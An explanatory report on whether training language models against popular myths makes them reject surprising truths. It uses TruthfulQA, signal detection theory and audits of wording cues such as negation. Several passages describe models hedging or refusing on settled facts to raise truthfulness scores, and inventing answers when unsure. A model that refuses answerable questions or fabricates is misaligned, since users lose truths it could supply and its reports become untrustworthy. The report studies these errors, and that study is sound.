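# Does training language models against popular myths make them doubt surprising truths?

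## Why models repeat popular falsehoods, and what the opposite error is

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. They learn from very large collections of human writing, which include many false claims, such as that a goldfish remembers for three seconds, that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and that humans use a tenth of their brains. Models learn these claims along with true ones. Since about 2021, developers have built tests for popular falsehoods and trained models to stop repeating them.

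But some claims that sound like myths are true. A model that has learned to reject myths may have become better at telling true claims from false ones, or it may only have become less willing to accept any surprising claim. It would get the same high score on a test of only myths in either case.

### How imitation produces false answers

In the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word the author actually wrote. Over billions of repetitions, this lowers the average of −log p(next word | preceding words), which does not depend on whether the text is true. If most passages that begin with a broken mirror go on to mention bad luck, a model that predicts bad luck does well by this measure.

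In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because it is common in the human text it was trained on. They contrast this with errors a model makes because it hasn't learned its training data well enough. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's model GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643, a mistake it hadn't picked up from human writing. A larger model that learned its data better should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but repeat more superstitions, because it has learned those better too.

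Human writing contains both myths and corrections of them, so a model may have learned both, and the surrounding text influences which one it produces. Lin and colleagues asked one GPT-3 model the same questions after different introductory texts. Its answers were truthful 12.5% of the time after a few sample answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and 58% of the time after an instruction to research each answer carefully and not fall for common myths. Because the model was the same, ignorance alone cannot explain a gap that large, although much of it comes from the model declining to answer.

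Developers have several ways to push a model toward the correction. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) lists filtering the training text for truthfulness, retrieving facts from trusted sources, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. That last method is a form of fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training on chosen material. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activations while it runs, which they call steering. In this report, "anti-myth training" means any fine-tuning, steering or prompting meant to stop a model from repeating popular falsehoods.

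Evans and colleagues also distinguish truthfulness, which means saying only what is true, from honesty, which means saying only what one believes. Repeating popular falsehoods and the opposite error both concern truthfulness, so one can check for them without settling whether a model believes anything.

### TruthfulQA, the starting point

Lin and colleagues published their test in September 2021, and much later work uses it or reacts to it. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, each based on something that some people wrongly believe. The three researchers tried draft questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently got right. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. Each question has true and false reference answers and a source for the true ones. The standard is literal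 truth about the real world, so a statement that holds only within a tradition ("Libras have friendly personalities") counts as false.

Of the models that Lin and colleagues first tested, GPT-3 with the instruction about myths did best and was truthful on 58% of the questions. The human score of 94% came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. This matters little because the gap is so wide. Newer models soon did better, especially WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, but it was still well short of the human score.

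The other well-known result is that the largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-3's truthful answers fell from 37% in its smallest version to 20% in its largest. This fits the theory of imitation, but an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, and small models often assert very little. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. When Lin and colleagues counted only answers that were both truthful and informative, the smallest version scored 14% and the largest 18%. The selection of questions matters too, since the researchers had chosen more than half of them because the largest GPT-3 answered them wrongly. On the 380 questions they had not filtered, the average truth score fell from 0.38 for the smallest version to 0.26 for the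 second largest, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest.

Two results besides that curve support the imitation explanation. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not give an empty answer. And when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question so that it no longer touched a misconception, the large models did well. For example, GPT-3 wrongly stated that broomsticks can be used for flying, but correctly stated that mops can be used to clean floors. The two questions had the same form, so the form probably didn't cause the error.

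Models have improved a great deal since. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the test's makers, introduced a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. It reported that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance, and that the most capable models now tended to score highest. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, lists scores from 73 to 82 for four other recent models, three from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek. These numbers are only a rough guide, because scores from different versions of the test are not comparable. The 2025 post attributes much of the improvement to the training that follows the imitation stage. Models without that training scored well below chat models of similar general ability.

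### The reversed error

A surprising truth is a true, well-supported claim that most people would guess to be false. The reversed error is treating a true claim as false or as a myth. Papers call this a false negative if they are counting truths and a false positive if they are counting myths. Because this makes results easy to misread, this report uses "reversed error" throughout.

The pairs below each set a myth beside a surprising truth on a similar subject.

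| Subject | Myth | Surprising truth |
|---|---|---|
| Government wrongdoing | The US government caused the attacks of 11 September 2001. | US health officials left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades in order to study the disease. |
| Space | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | Earth's gravity pulls on astronauts aboard the International Space Station. |
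| Law | It is illegal to drive barefoot in Texas. | First cousins may marry in California. |

Most of these come from TruthfulQA's questions and the answers that Lin and colleagues graded. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) uses the false belief about the Great Wall as one of its examples in building new test items.

Some truths in the table, such as the claims about gravity and cousins, correct widespread mistakes, so training against popular misconceptions may well have included them as right answers. The Tuskegee claim corrects no familiar myth. It resembles a conspiracy theory, but the government really did secretly harm its own citizens. If anti-myth training causes reversed errors, we would expect to find them on claims like this. GPT-3 did not make the error in the one example that Lin and colleagues print. Although instructed to avoid myths, it named the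 Tuskegee experiment when asked what harmful policies the government had hidden. They chose that example to show how answers vary with the prompt, so it is weak evidence either way.

A model that makes the opposite error may deny a surprising truth outright, for example by calling the Tuskegee study a conspiracy theory. It may hedge needlessly, saying that some people claim the study took place or that the evidence is disputed, when the matter is settled. Or it may refuse to answer a question that it could have answered correctly. All of these leave the user without a truth that the model could have supplied, but TruthfulQA's grading treats them very differently. A false statement gets a truth score of 0. A true statement that begins with "I'm not sure, but I think" gets 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.5, and "I have no comment" gets 1.0. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that answered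 every question with "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful by their definition.

They added a separate score for informativeness because of this. GPT-3's headline result of 58% came from a prompt that told it to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Compared with the standard prompt, truthful answers rose from 20% to 58%, but answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. A truthfulness score can therefore almost triple with nearly all of the gain coming from uninformative answers. This doesn't show that the model had begun to doubt truths, since the questions were designed to elicit false answers and the prompt told it to decline when unsure. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), a later study of other languages, also reports that informativeness plays a critical role in judging truthfulness.

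Refusal is often the right response, and a model that never refuses can make the different mistake of inventing answers. According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, when Google's earlier model Gemini 3 Pro could not supply an answer on one test of factual knowledge, it made one up 88% of the time. A refusal or hedge is a reversed error only if the claim is true and the evidence is good enough to say so plainly.

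TruthfulQA's automated grader provides a small example of flat denial. Because human grading is slow, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, GPT-judge, to label answers as true or false. It marked as false the human participant's true explanation that Earth's gravity acts on the space station and everyone in it. GPT-judge agreed with the human graders on 89.5% of the participant's answers, of which the graders had found only 6% false. Even if GPT-judge had passed all of those false answers, it must also have rejected true ones, amounting to at least 4.5% of the participant's answers. Approving every answer would have produced 94% agreement. Lin and colleagues attribute the mistakes to long, qualified or indirect answers, which were rare in GPT-judge's training data, so how surprising the answers were may not have mattered.

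### Discrimination and criterion

Psychologists who study perception and memory have long separated a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes. Their standard tool for this, signal detection theory, applies equally well to a model that judges claims.

Suppose a model reads 100 myths and 100 surprising truths and either accepts or rejects each one. Developers then train it against myths and repeat the test. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

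| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Myths accepted | 40 | 10 |
| Truths accepted | 90 | 60 |
| Score on myths alone | 60% | 90% |
| Reversed errors | 10 | 40 |
| Total accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.51 |

A developer who tested only the myths would see accuracy rise from 60% to 90%. Accuracy over the whole set is unchanged, and the model now rejects four times as many truths.

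The theory supposes that each claim produces some degree of support in the judge. True claims produce more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts whatever exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A higher c means that the judge demands more support and so rejects more claims of every kind. If H is the share of truths accepted and F the share of myths accepted, then

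d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Before training, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.40) = −0.25, which gives d′ = 1.53 and c = −0.51. After training, z(0.60) = 0.25 and z(0.10) = −1.28. The difference is the same and the sum has changed sign. The training moved the threshold by about one standard deviation and taught the model nothing about which claims are true.

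If the model had really learned to tell myths from truths better, it might have accepted only 10 myths while still accepting 90 truths. That would have raised d′ to 2.56, put c at zero and brought total accuracy to 90%. A rise in the criterion is not always harmful, though. The model in the example began by accepting claims too readily, and if training had stopped at c = 0, it would have accepted about 78 truths and 22 myths, for a total accuracy of 78%. The harm came from raising the criterion past zero. The best threshold also depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are true, which is one half in the example.

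The formulas assume that support for truths and support for myths follow bell curves of equal width, which may not hold for a given model. If a model gives graded scores, the AUC (area under the curve) avoids this assumption. It is the chance that a randomly chosen truth scores higher than a randomly chosen myth, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model in the example has an AUC of about 0.86 both before and after training.

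Evans and colleagues write that if people cannot reliably tell an AI system's truths from its falsehoods, "disbelieving falsehoods will also mean disbelieving truths." When a judge's ability to tell the two apart (d′) is fixed, the judge can lower the share of falsehoods they believe (F) only by also lowering the share of truths they believe (H).

The same reasoning shows a limit of the two-answer version of TruthfulQA. A model that must choose between two answers can pick the better supported one, no matter how much support it would need to accept a claim presented alone. Apart from any clues in the wording, the test therefore measures discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. A model could score near the human level on it and still reject a large share of surprising truths when users raised them one at a time.

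Thresholds do shift in released systems. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net accuracy score is slightly lower. The threshold here governs whether the model answers at all, and it appears to have moved down, because better discrimination would have added correct answers without adding incorrect ones.

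## What a model can infer when every popular claim in its data is false

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on several hundred questions like those in TruthfulQA. Each question is about a popular claim that is false, and the model learns to answer with the correction. Training strengthens whatever produces the right answers, and several habits would do that, including rejecting every popular claim.

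### Rules that fit the same data

A model that learned to reject all popular claims would be using a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted the pictures by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It learned location. Its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, but it did well on new pictures with the old layout, so testing on those could not have exposed the problem.

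A set of corrected myths is also consistent with several rules the model could learn. One is to check the evidence, that is, to accept a claim if the text from pretraining (the long first stage of training) supports it. A model that did this more consistently would reject more myths without rejecting any more truths.

The model could instead reject any claim that sounds like folklore. Myths about food, animals, the body and government plots tend to share subjects and phrasing, which a model could learn to recognise. It would still accept that Paris is the capital of France, but it might reject a true account of the Tuskegee study because it resembles myths about government plots.

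A model could instead learn to prefer the negated or qualified answer. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) mention in a footnote to *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that many TruthfulQA questions assume something false and that "no" is often correct. A model with this habit would wrongly deny some true claims, depending on how the user phrased the question. First cousins may marry in California, so "no" is right if someone asks whether the marriage is illegal there and wrong if someone asks whether it is allowed. A surface cue is a feature of wording that predicts the right answer without bearing on the truth. Later audits have measured how well such cues predict the correct answers in TruthfulQA.

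Finally, the model could learn to write like a careful source, such as an encyclopedia or a public health agency. These sources report surprising truths as well as correct myths, so a model that learned their content would rarely reject a surprising truth as a myth. If it copied only their cautious tone, it would hedge on settled matters.

Only true claims that look like myths can distinguish these four rules, just as moving the stars revealed that the network had learned location.

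### How the share of truths moves the threshold

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays. It had learned to identify each scan's hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. A language model could do something similar by recognising that a question concerns a popular belief and relying on how often such beliefs were true in its training data.

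Using a base rate is not a mistake in itself. A judge who weighs evidence perfectly should also be harder to convince when most of the claims they meet are false. Let p be the share of claims that are true, and let x be the support for a particular claim. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common that level of support is among truths than among myths. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the claim is true = p/(1 − p) × likelihood ratio

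A judge who wants to make as few mistakes as possible accepts the claim when these odds exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio must exceed (1 − p)/p. If support follows two bell curves of equal width, with centres at d′/2 for truths and −d′/2 for myths, the likelihood ratio at x is e^(d′x). Taking logarithms gives the threshold:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

This is the formula that *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives for human observers, in the special case where both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

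The invented model that accepted 90 of 100 truths and 40 of 100 myths had a d′ of 1.535 before rounding. An ideal judge with that d′ would accept the claims above the threshold, which make up a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of truths and Φ(−d′/2 − c) of myths, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two formulas to model how people recognise items they have seen before.

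| Share of true claims in training (p) | c | Truths accepted | Myths accepted | Accuracy on the training mix | Accuracy on a half-true set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 78% | 22% | 78% | 78% |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 52% | 7% | 83% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 25% | 1% | 91% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 2.99 | 1% | under 0.1% | 99% | 51% |

The judge is equally good at telling truths from myths in every row. When one claim in ten is true, it achieves the highest accuracy possible with its d′, yet it rejects about three quarters of the truths. That accuracy is 91%, barely better than the 90% it would get by rejecting everything. If no popular claim in the data is true, p is zero, the threshold is infinite, and the ideal judge rejects everything.

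Unequal penalties for the two kinds of error can raise the threshold even when the data are balanced. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is, say, more than 90% confident. A wrong answer would lose nine points, a right one would earn one point, and "I don't know" would earn nothing. If half the claims are true, a judge facing those stakes needs a likelihood ratio above 9 to accept one, which again puts c at 1.43. So a developer who penalised repeated myths much more heavily than lost truths could cause reversed errors even with a balanced training set. Locke and Robinson point out that when the base rate and the penalties are both uneven, their effects on the threshold add up.

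Training can also push a model in the other direction. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model trained to do well on them should learn to guess. That would discourage needless refusals but do little about flat denials, because a test that marks answers simply right or wrong scores a confident "that's a myth" like any other answer.

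### Whether the shift would carry over

The calculation assumes that the model applies the threshold it learned in training to every claim that resembles the training items. An ideal judge would reset it when the mix changed, but nothing in a user's question about Tuskegee tells the model that the mix is now different. (Whether surprise is itself a fair reason for doubt is a separate matter.)

People adjust to how common fakes are. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking photo IDs, those who saw few fakes were more willing to accept an ID than those who saw more. The share of fakes had no measurable effect on d′, which measures how well people tell real IDs from fake ones. But according to Locke and Robinson, people usually move their threshold less than an ideal judge would.

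Language models also respond to base rates, though by erratic amounts. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Across different versions of the models, sets of texts and orders of the answer options, the criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the expected direction. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. Discrimination changed much less and in no consistent direction. Before fine-tuning, the models moved their answers 6% to 51% as much as an ideal observer would. After fine-tuning, five of the six moved them 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as an ideal observer would. The formula therefore seems to predict the direction of the shift correctly but its size poorly. These models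 read the base rate in the prompt, whereas a model trained on myths would have to learn it from examples.

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, come closer to that situation. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on one dataset at a time and tested it on others. One dataset held product reviews from the shopping site Flipkart, about 20% of them negative, and they made a balanced version in which half were negative. On film reviews, the model trained on the balanced version was more inclined to call a review negative, as the base-rate account predicts. It scored 58%, while the model trained on the original version scored 77%. But negative Flipkart reviews are longer than positive ones, and Krishna and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat long reviews as negative. The model trained on the balanced version was also the better of the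 two at detecting toxic text. A bias toward one answer can evidently carry over to new material, but it is hard to predict when it will or to tell whether the base rate is the cause.

Prompts can have a similar effect without any training. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a paper on warning models about misinformation, reports that most of the methods tested changed models' criterion for accepting claims more than their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

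### Why the training might do no harm

Well-documented surprising truths usually appear many times in the text a model learns from before anyone trains it against myths. Accounts of the Tuskegee study, for example, are common in books, news and encyclopedias, and a few hundred corrected myths add little to all that text. Training against myths may only need to change which learned claims the model produces.

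Joshi and colleagues suggest how that could work. Pretraining text comes from many sources, and the reliable ones resemble one another in style and in what they assert. A model that is good at predicting text would learn to group reliable sources into a "persona" and use it to predict what such a source would write on any subject. Fine-tuning on corrections then makes the model use that persona on every subject, including those the corrections never mention.

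To test this, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on 80% of TruthfulQA and tested it on the remaining 164 questions. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated grader, and from 32% to 58% according to the researchers' own grading. Training on false answers made the model less truthful, and training on ordinary question-and-answer sets did not help. The model also improved on whole categories of questions left out of training, and fewer than 200 training questions were enough to produce most of the improvement. They conclude that the model learned something general, since learning that blood type has no influence on personality teaches it nothing about whether one day's weather reflects the climate.

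But a preference for "no" would transfer to the left-out categories just as well, because they also consist of questions about false beliefs. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues accept that the features behind the persona could be spurious.

Their second experiment gives the idea better support, though in an artificial setting. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic written by invented authors. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and the authors differed in how often they used the true one. When some authors were reliable on every operator, the models correctly expected a reliable author to be right about an operator they had never seen that author use. Without such a group, they made no consistent prediction. The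 researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Whichever author the model was imitating, the probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, far more often than answers to unrelated sums. The model apparently worked out both answers and then chose one. If large language models do the same with popular beliefs, anti-myth training could change which answer they choose without changing what they know about surprising truths.

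More recent work extends the idea from truthfulness to character in general. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds evidence from model activations. Directions that correspond to character traits appear early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model.

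Even if training does select a persona, it matters which one. A careful scientist and a professional debunker would both answer questions about myths correctly, so training only on myths doesn't favor the scientist. Nearly every popular claim in a debunker's columns turns out to be false, so a model that had learned to continue such columns would predict that the next claim is false too.

A model's answers also may not reflect the information it has. Laubrock fine-tuned one model, OLMo 2, on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in one version added about 2,000 news articles correctly labelled as human or AI writing. Adding the articles raised the model's d′ for telling AI from human writing from −0.30 to 4.28 on new articles. On short chat messages, d′ fell from 0.04 to −0.58, so the model now rated human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. This happened because the features that indicate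 AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. A probe could still tell the chats apart nearly as well as before, so the training had not removed the information the model needed to classify them.

In the same study, fine-tuning helped a model called Apertus. Before fine-tuning, the model judged nearly all negated statements about geography to be false, including the true ones, although a probe could separate the true from the false perfectly. Afterwards, the model's own answers were perfect too. Its fine-tuning data probably included thousands of requests to judge statements true or false. Laubrock's search cannot show that these requests caused the improvement, but it suggests that developers may avoid the worst of the base-rate effect because they seldom train on myths alone, and every true claim in the mix raises p.

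### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about surprising truths.

| What the model learned | Surprising truths after training | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| To check the evidence | It accepts as many as before, or more | d′ rises, and rewording a claim makes little difference |
| To demand more support for any claim like those in training | It rejects many, starting with those it has weaker evidence for | c rises while d′ stays the same, and adding true claims to the training data undoes the change |
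| To reject what sounds like folklore | It rejects those that resemble myths and accepts duller ones | Stating the same truth in plain, technical language restores acceptance |
| To prefer negated or qualified answers | It accepts or rejects them depending on the question, or hedges | Reversing the question reverses the error |
| To write like a careful source | It accepts those that careful sources report | Truths on subjects absent from the training data do as well as the rest |
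| To write like a debunker | It calls them myths, even if well documented | A probe still identifies the claim as true |

A model could learn several of these at once, and some results fit more than one row. For example, if a probe still identifies a rejected claim as true, that result would fit any account in which the model keeps its knowledge and changes only its answers. A rise in c could come from a higher threshold for all popular claims or from a tendency to reject folksy wording. Testing the same fact in different wordings would distinguish these two causes.

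## Audits of TruthfulQA: what its wording gives away

A model can only learn a shortcut if its training data contain one. Several researchers have looked for shortcuts in TruthfulQA by trying to pick out the true answers without seeing the questions.

### Guessing with the question hidden

In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, who were working on a Google DeepMind project, published an analysis of 256 questions from TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version, in which each question has one correct answer and several incorrect ones. They found two tricks for picking the correct answer without knowing any facts.

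One trick is to rule out any answer that implies another. For example, one question asks whether water can be turned into wine. If Jesus did it, or if miracles allow it, then the option "Yes, water can be turned into wine" must be correct too. Only one option is correct, so it can't be the one about Jesus or the one about miracles. Turner estimates that this trick alone settles at least a quarter of the questions. (His first estimate was 38%, but he lowered it after a colleague found a mistake in his logic.)

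The other trick is to choose the answer that least resembles the rest. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. Five of the six options describe something dramatic, such as drowning or falling in love with yourself, and the correct one is that nothing happens.

Always choosing the odd one out would score 73%, compared with 22% for random guessing. Combining the tricks would score 79.6%, close to the 80.8% that was the best result of any model by November 2024. But the 79.6% is theoretical. It relies on Turner's own labels for which options were odd or implied others, and he thinks it may be slightly too high. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the tricks without seeing the questions, it scored 66.6%, still above the 60% that GPT-4 scored on its release.

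The tricks work because of how Lin and colleagues wrote the answers. They needed reference answers for grading whatever a model might write, so they wrote several versions of each. For false answers, they also searched the internet for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories about the subject. For example, the false answers to a question about the location of Walt Disney's body say that it is frozen, in suspended animation, or buried under Disneyland. Overlap between the false answers still causes trouble for researchers who reuse them. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) reports that a human check found incorrect options with the same meaning, which led the researchers to replace 10 of their 150 test questions.

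Lin and colleagues computed the probability of each answer separately, so the options never appeared side by side and the model was not exposed to these tricks. Many later users gave the model all the options at once and asked it to choose.

Neither trick would cause reversed errors in ordinary use, because both depend on comparing options, and a user who asks about the Tuskegee study gives the model only one claim to judge. A preference for certain wording is more worrying, because a model could apply it to a single claim.

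### The two-answer version

TruthfulQA's makers responded with the version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer per question. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they picked each incorrect answer by hand to express the relevant misconception, and kept it similar to the correct answer in format and length where they could. This version has 790 of the original 817 questions, because the other 27 have no selected incorrect answer.

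The makers also doubted that models had been using the tricks much, because models' scores on the old and new versions were very highly correlated. Their second argument was that nearly all models scored higher with two options, whereas a model that relied on comparing options should have done worse with fewer to compare. This argument is weak. Random guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 22% with the original set, so scores would probably have risen whether or not models had been using the tricks.

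With only two options, no answer can be the odd one out, but true and false answers can still differ in other ways. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between the two answers without seeing the question. After training on half of the pairs, it chose correctly on 83% of the other half. DeBERTa, an older model about an eighth of the size, did about as well.

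Some of that 83% may come from knowledge rather than wording. A person can choose between growing watermelons in your stomach and watermelon seeds passing through your digestive system without seeing the question, and so can a model trained on text about digestion. Measuring how much the wording alone gives away requires a judge with no factual knowledge.

### Six features of the wording

Namjoo and colleagues built such a judge in 2026. For each answer they computed six numbers:

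- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negations it contains
- how much of it consists of hedges, such as "might" or "typically"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- how varied its words are, measured as the share that are distinct

They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It uses no language model, so it contains no facts about the world, such as what happens to watermelon seeds. They trained it on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every pair.

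The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. Namjoo and colleagues note that this accuracy is higher than the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026. However, the leaderboard measures how models answer the questions, and other reports give recent models scores well above 70%. The result also isn't directly comparable with Chandak and colleagues' 83%, because the classifier judged answers one at a time and Qwen3-4B compared two. If support follows bell curves of equal width, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and an AUC of 0.715 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8. A model could therefore appear to discriminate fairly well between true and false answers on this test without knowing any of the facts.

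Most of the signal comes from negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Since there are equal numbers of true and false answers, an answer that opens this way is true about 81% of the time. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, which makes sense because the test has many questions like the one about the reflection in the lake. Removing both negation features lowers the AUC from 0.715 to 0.592. Removing only the feature for opening with a negation makes almost no difference, because the count of negations already includes opening ones.

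Hedging matters much less, since the AUC falls only to 0.707 without it. True answers are only slightly longer than false ones, averaging 9.4 words against 8.6. Training on these answers would therefore push a model toward negations much more strongly than toward hedging.

The six features may miss subtler differences in tone. *How does an LLM explain it’s unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, a forum post, describes a language model that sorted the newer version's answers into two groups without being given labels. The model described one group as nuanced or context-dependent and the other as exaggerated or oversimplified. It also described the groups as factually correct and incorrect, so we can't tell how much it relied on tone.

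Other tests have such cues too. Among the 14 tests that Namjoo and colleagues audited, TruthfulQA had the third-highest AUC. The highest was 0.973, for HaluEval QA, a test of invented answers. Its invented answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3. A rule that long answers are false would work very well there but slightly worse than guessing on TruthfulQA.

### Pruning the test to 476 pairs

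Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that did most to give the answers away. Their method scores each pair by

b = Σ |βf| × |Δf|

where Δf is the difference between the true and the false answer on feature f, measured in standard deviations, and βf is the weight the classifier gives that feature. The sum includes only the features on which the pair leans the same way as the whole set. For example, if the true answer has more negations than the false one, the difference counts towards the score, because true answers generally have more. If it has fewer, negation adds nothing.

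The method removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier, rescores the remaining pairs, and repeats this until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then restores any removed pairs that it can without exceeding the limit. With a limit of 0.53, it ended with 476 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and restored. The classifier was right on 52.2% of those 476 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528. Retraining after each removal was essential, because when the researchers scored the pairs once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

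The smaller set keeps 78 of the 100 pairs in the category "Misconceptions" but only 6 of the 22 about superstitions and 1 of the 10 about politics. So many superstition pairs were probably cut because the right answer to those questions is often that nothing happens.

If some models had relied on negation much more than others, pruning should have changed their ranking, but the ranking changed little. Across 14 open models, the rankings on the full and pruned sets had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 would mean the same order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. This suggests that negation explains little of the difference between models, although it could still raise all their scores by a similar amount.

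Pruning also doesn't change the base rate of false beliefs, because the remaining questions are still about things that people wrongly believe. Training on the 476 pairs would do little to make a model favor "no", but the model could still learn that popular beliefs are false.

### Reversing the cues

To see what happens when the cues mislead, Namjoo and colleagues created 131 new pairs that reverse them. Each true answer has 7 to 10 words and no negation or hedge. Each false answer has 13 to 18 words, opens with a negation, and contains exactly one hedge. For example, on whether juice cleanses can detox your body, the true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets." The false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice" and adds that the liver often can't cope with modern pollutants alone.

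Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the pairs, following instructions to give true answers that would surprise readers and false answers that most people would find intuitive. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked which answers were true, and the researchers then checked every pair against written sources. The set includes no survey showing that people find the true answers surprising. The true answers also correct familiar myths, like the one about gravity on the space station. None was designed to resemble a myth the way the Tuskegee claim does.

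Without changing the models, Namjoo and colleagues trained probes on nine of them to separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones. They trained one set of probes on all 790 pairs and another on the pruned 476, then had each probe choose between the two answers in each new pair. For comparison, they also had Claude write 131 natural pairs, which answer open-ended questions on neutral subjects. They told it to write naturally and not to think about features such as negation or length.

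| Model probed | Reversed pairs, full training set | Reversed pairs, pruned training set | Natural pairs, full training set | Natural pairs, pruned training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% | 53.4% | 48.1% |
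| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.9% | 67.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 63.4% |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4% | 68.7% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| None (six features only) | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

The Llama probe chose the negated myth over the plain truth in almost three quarters of the reversed pairs after training on the full set, but did about as well as guessing after training on the pruned set. The first five models in the table improved significantly on the reversed pairs, while the other four showed no significant change. The smaller size of the pruned set doesn't explain the gains, because accuracy on the reversed pairs, averaged over the nine models, was 49% after training on the full set, 43% after training on random sets of 476 pairs, and 59% after training on the pruned set.

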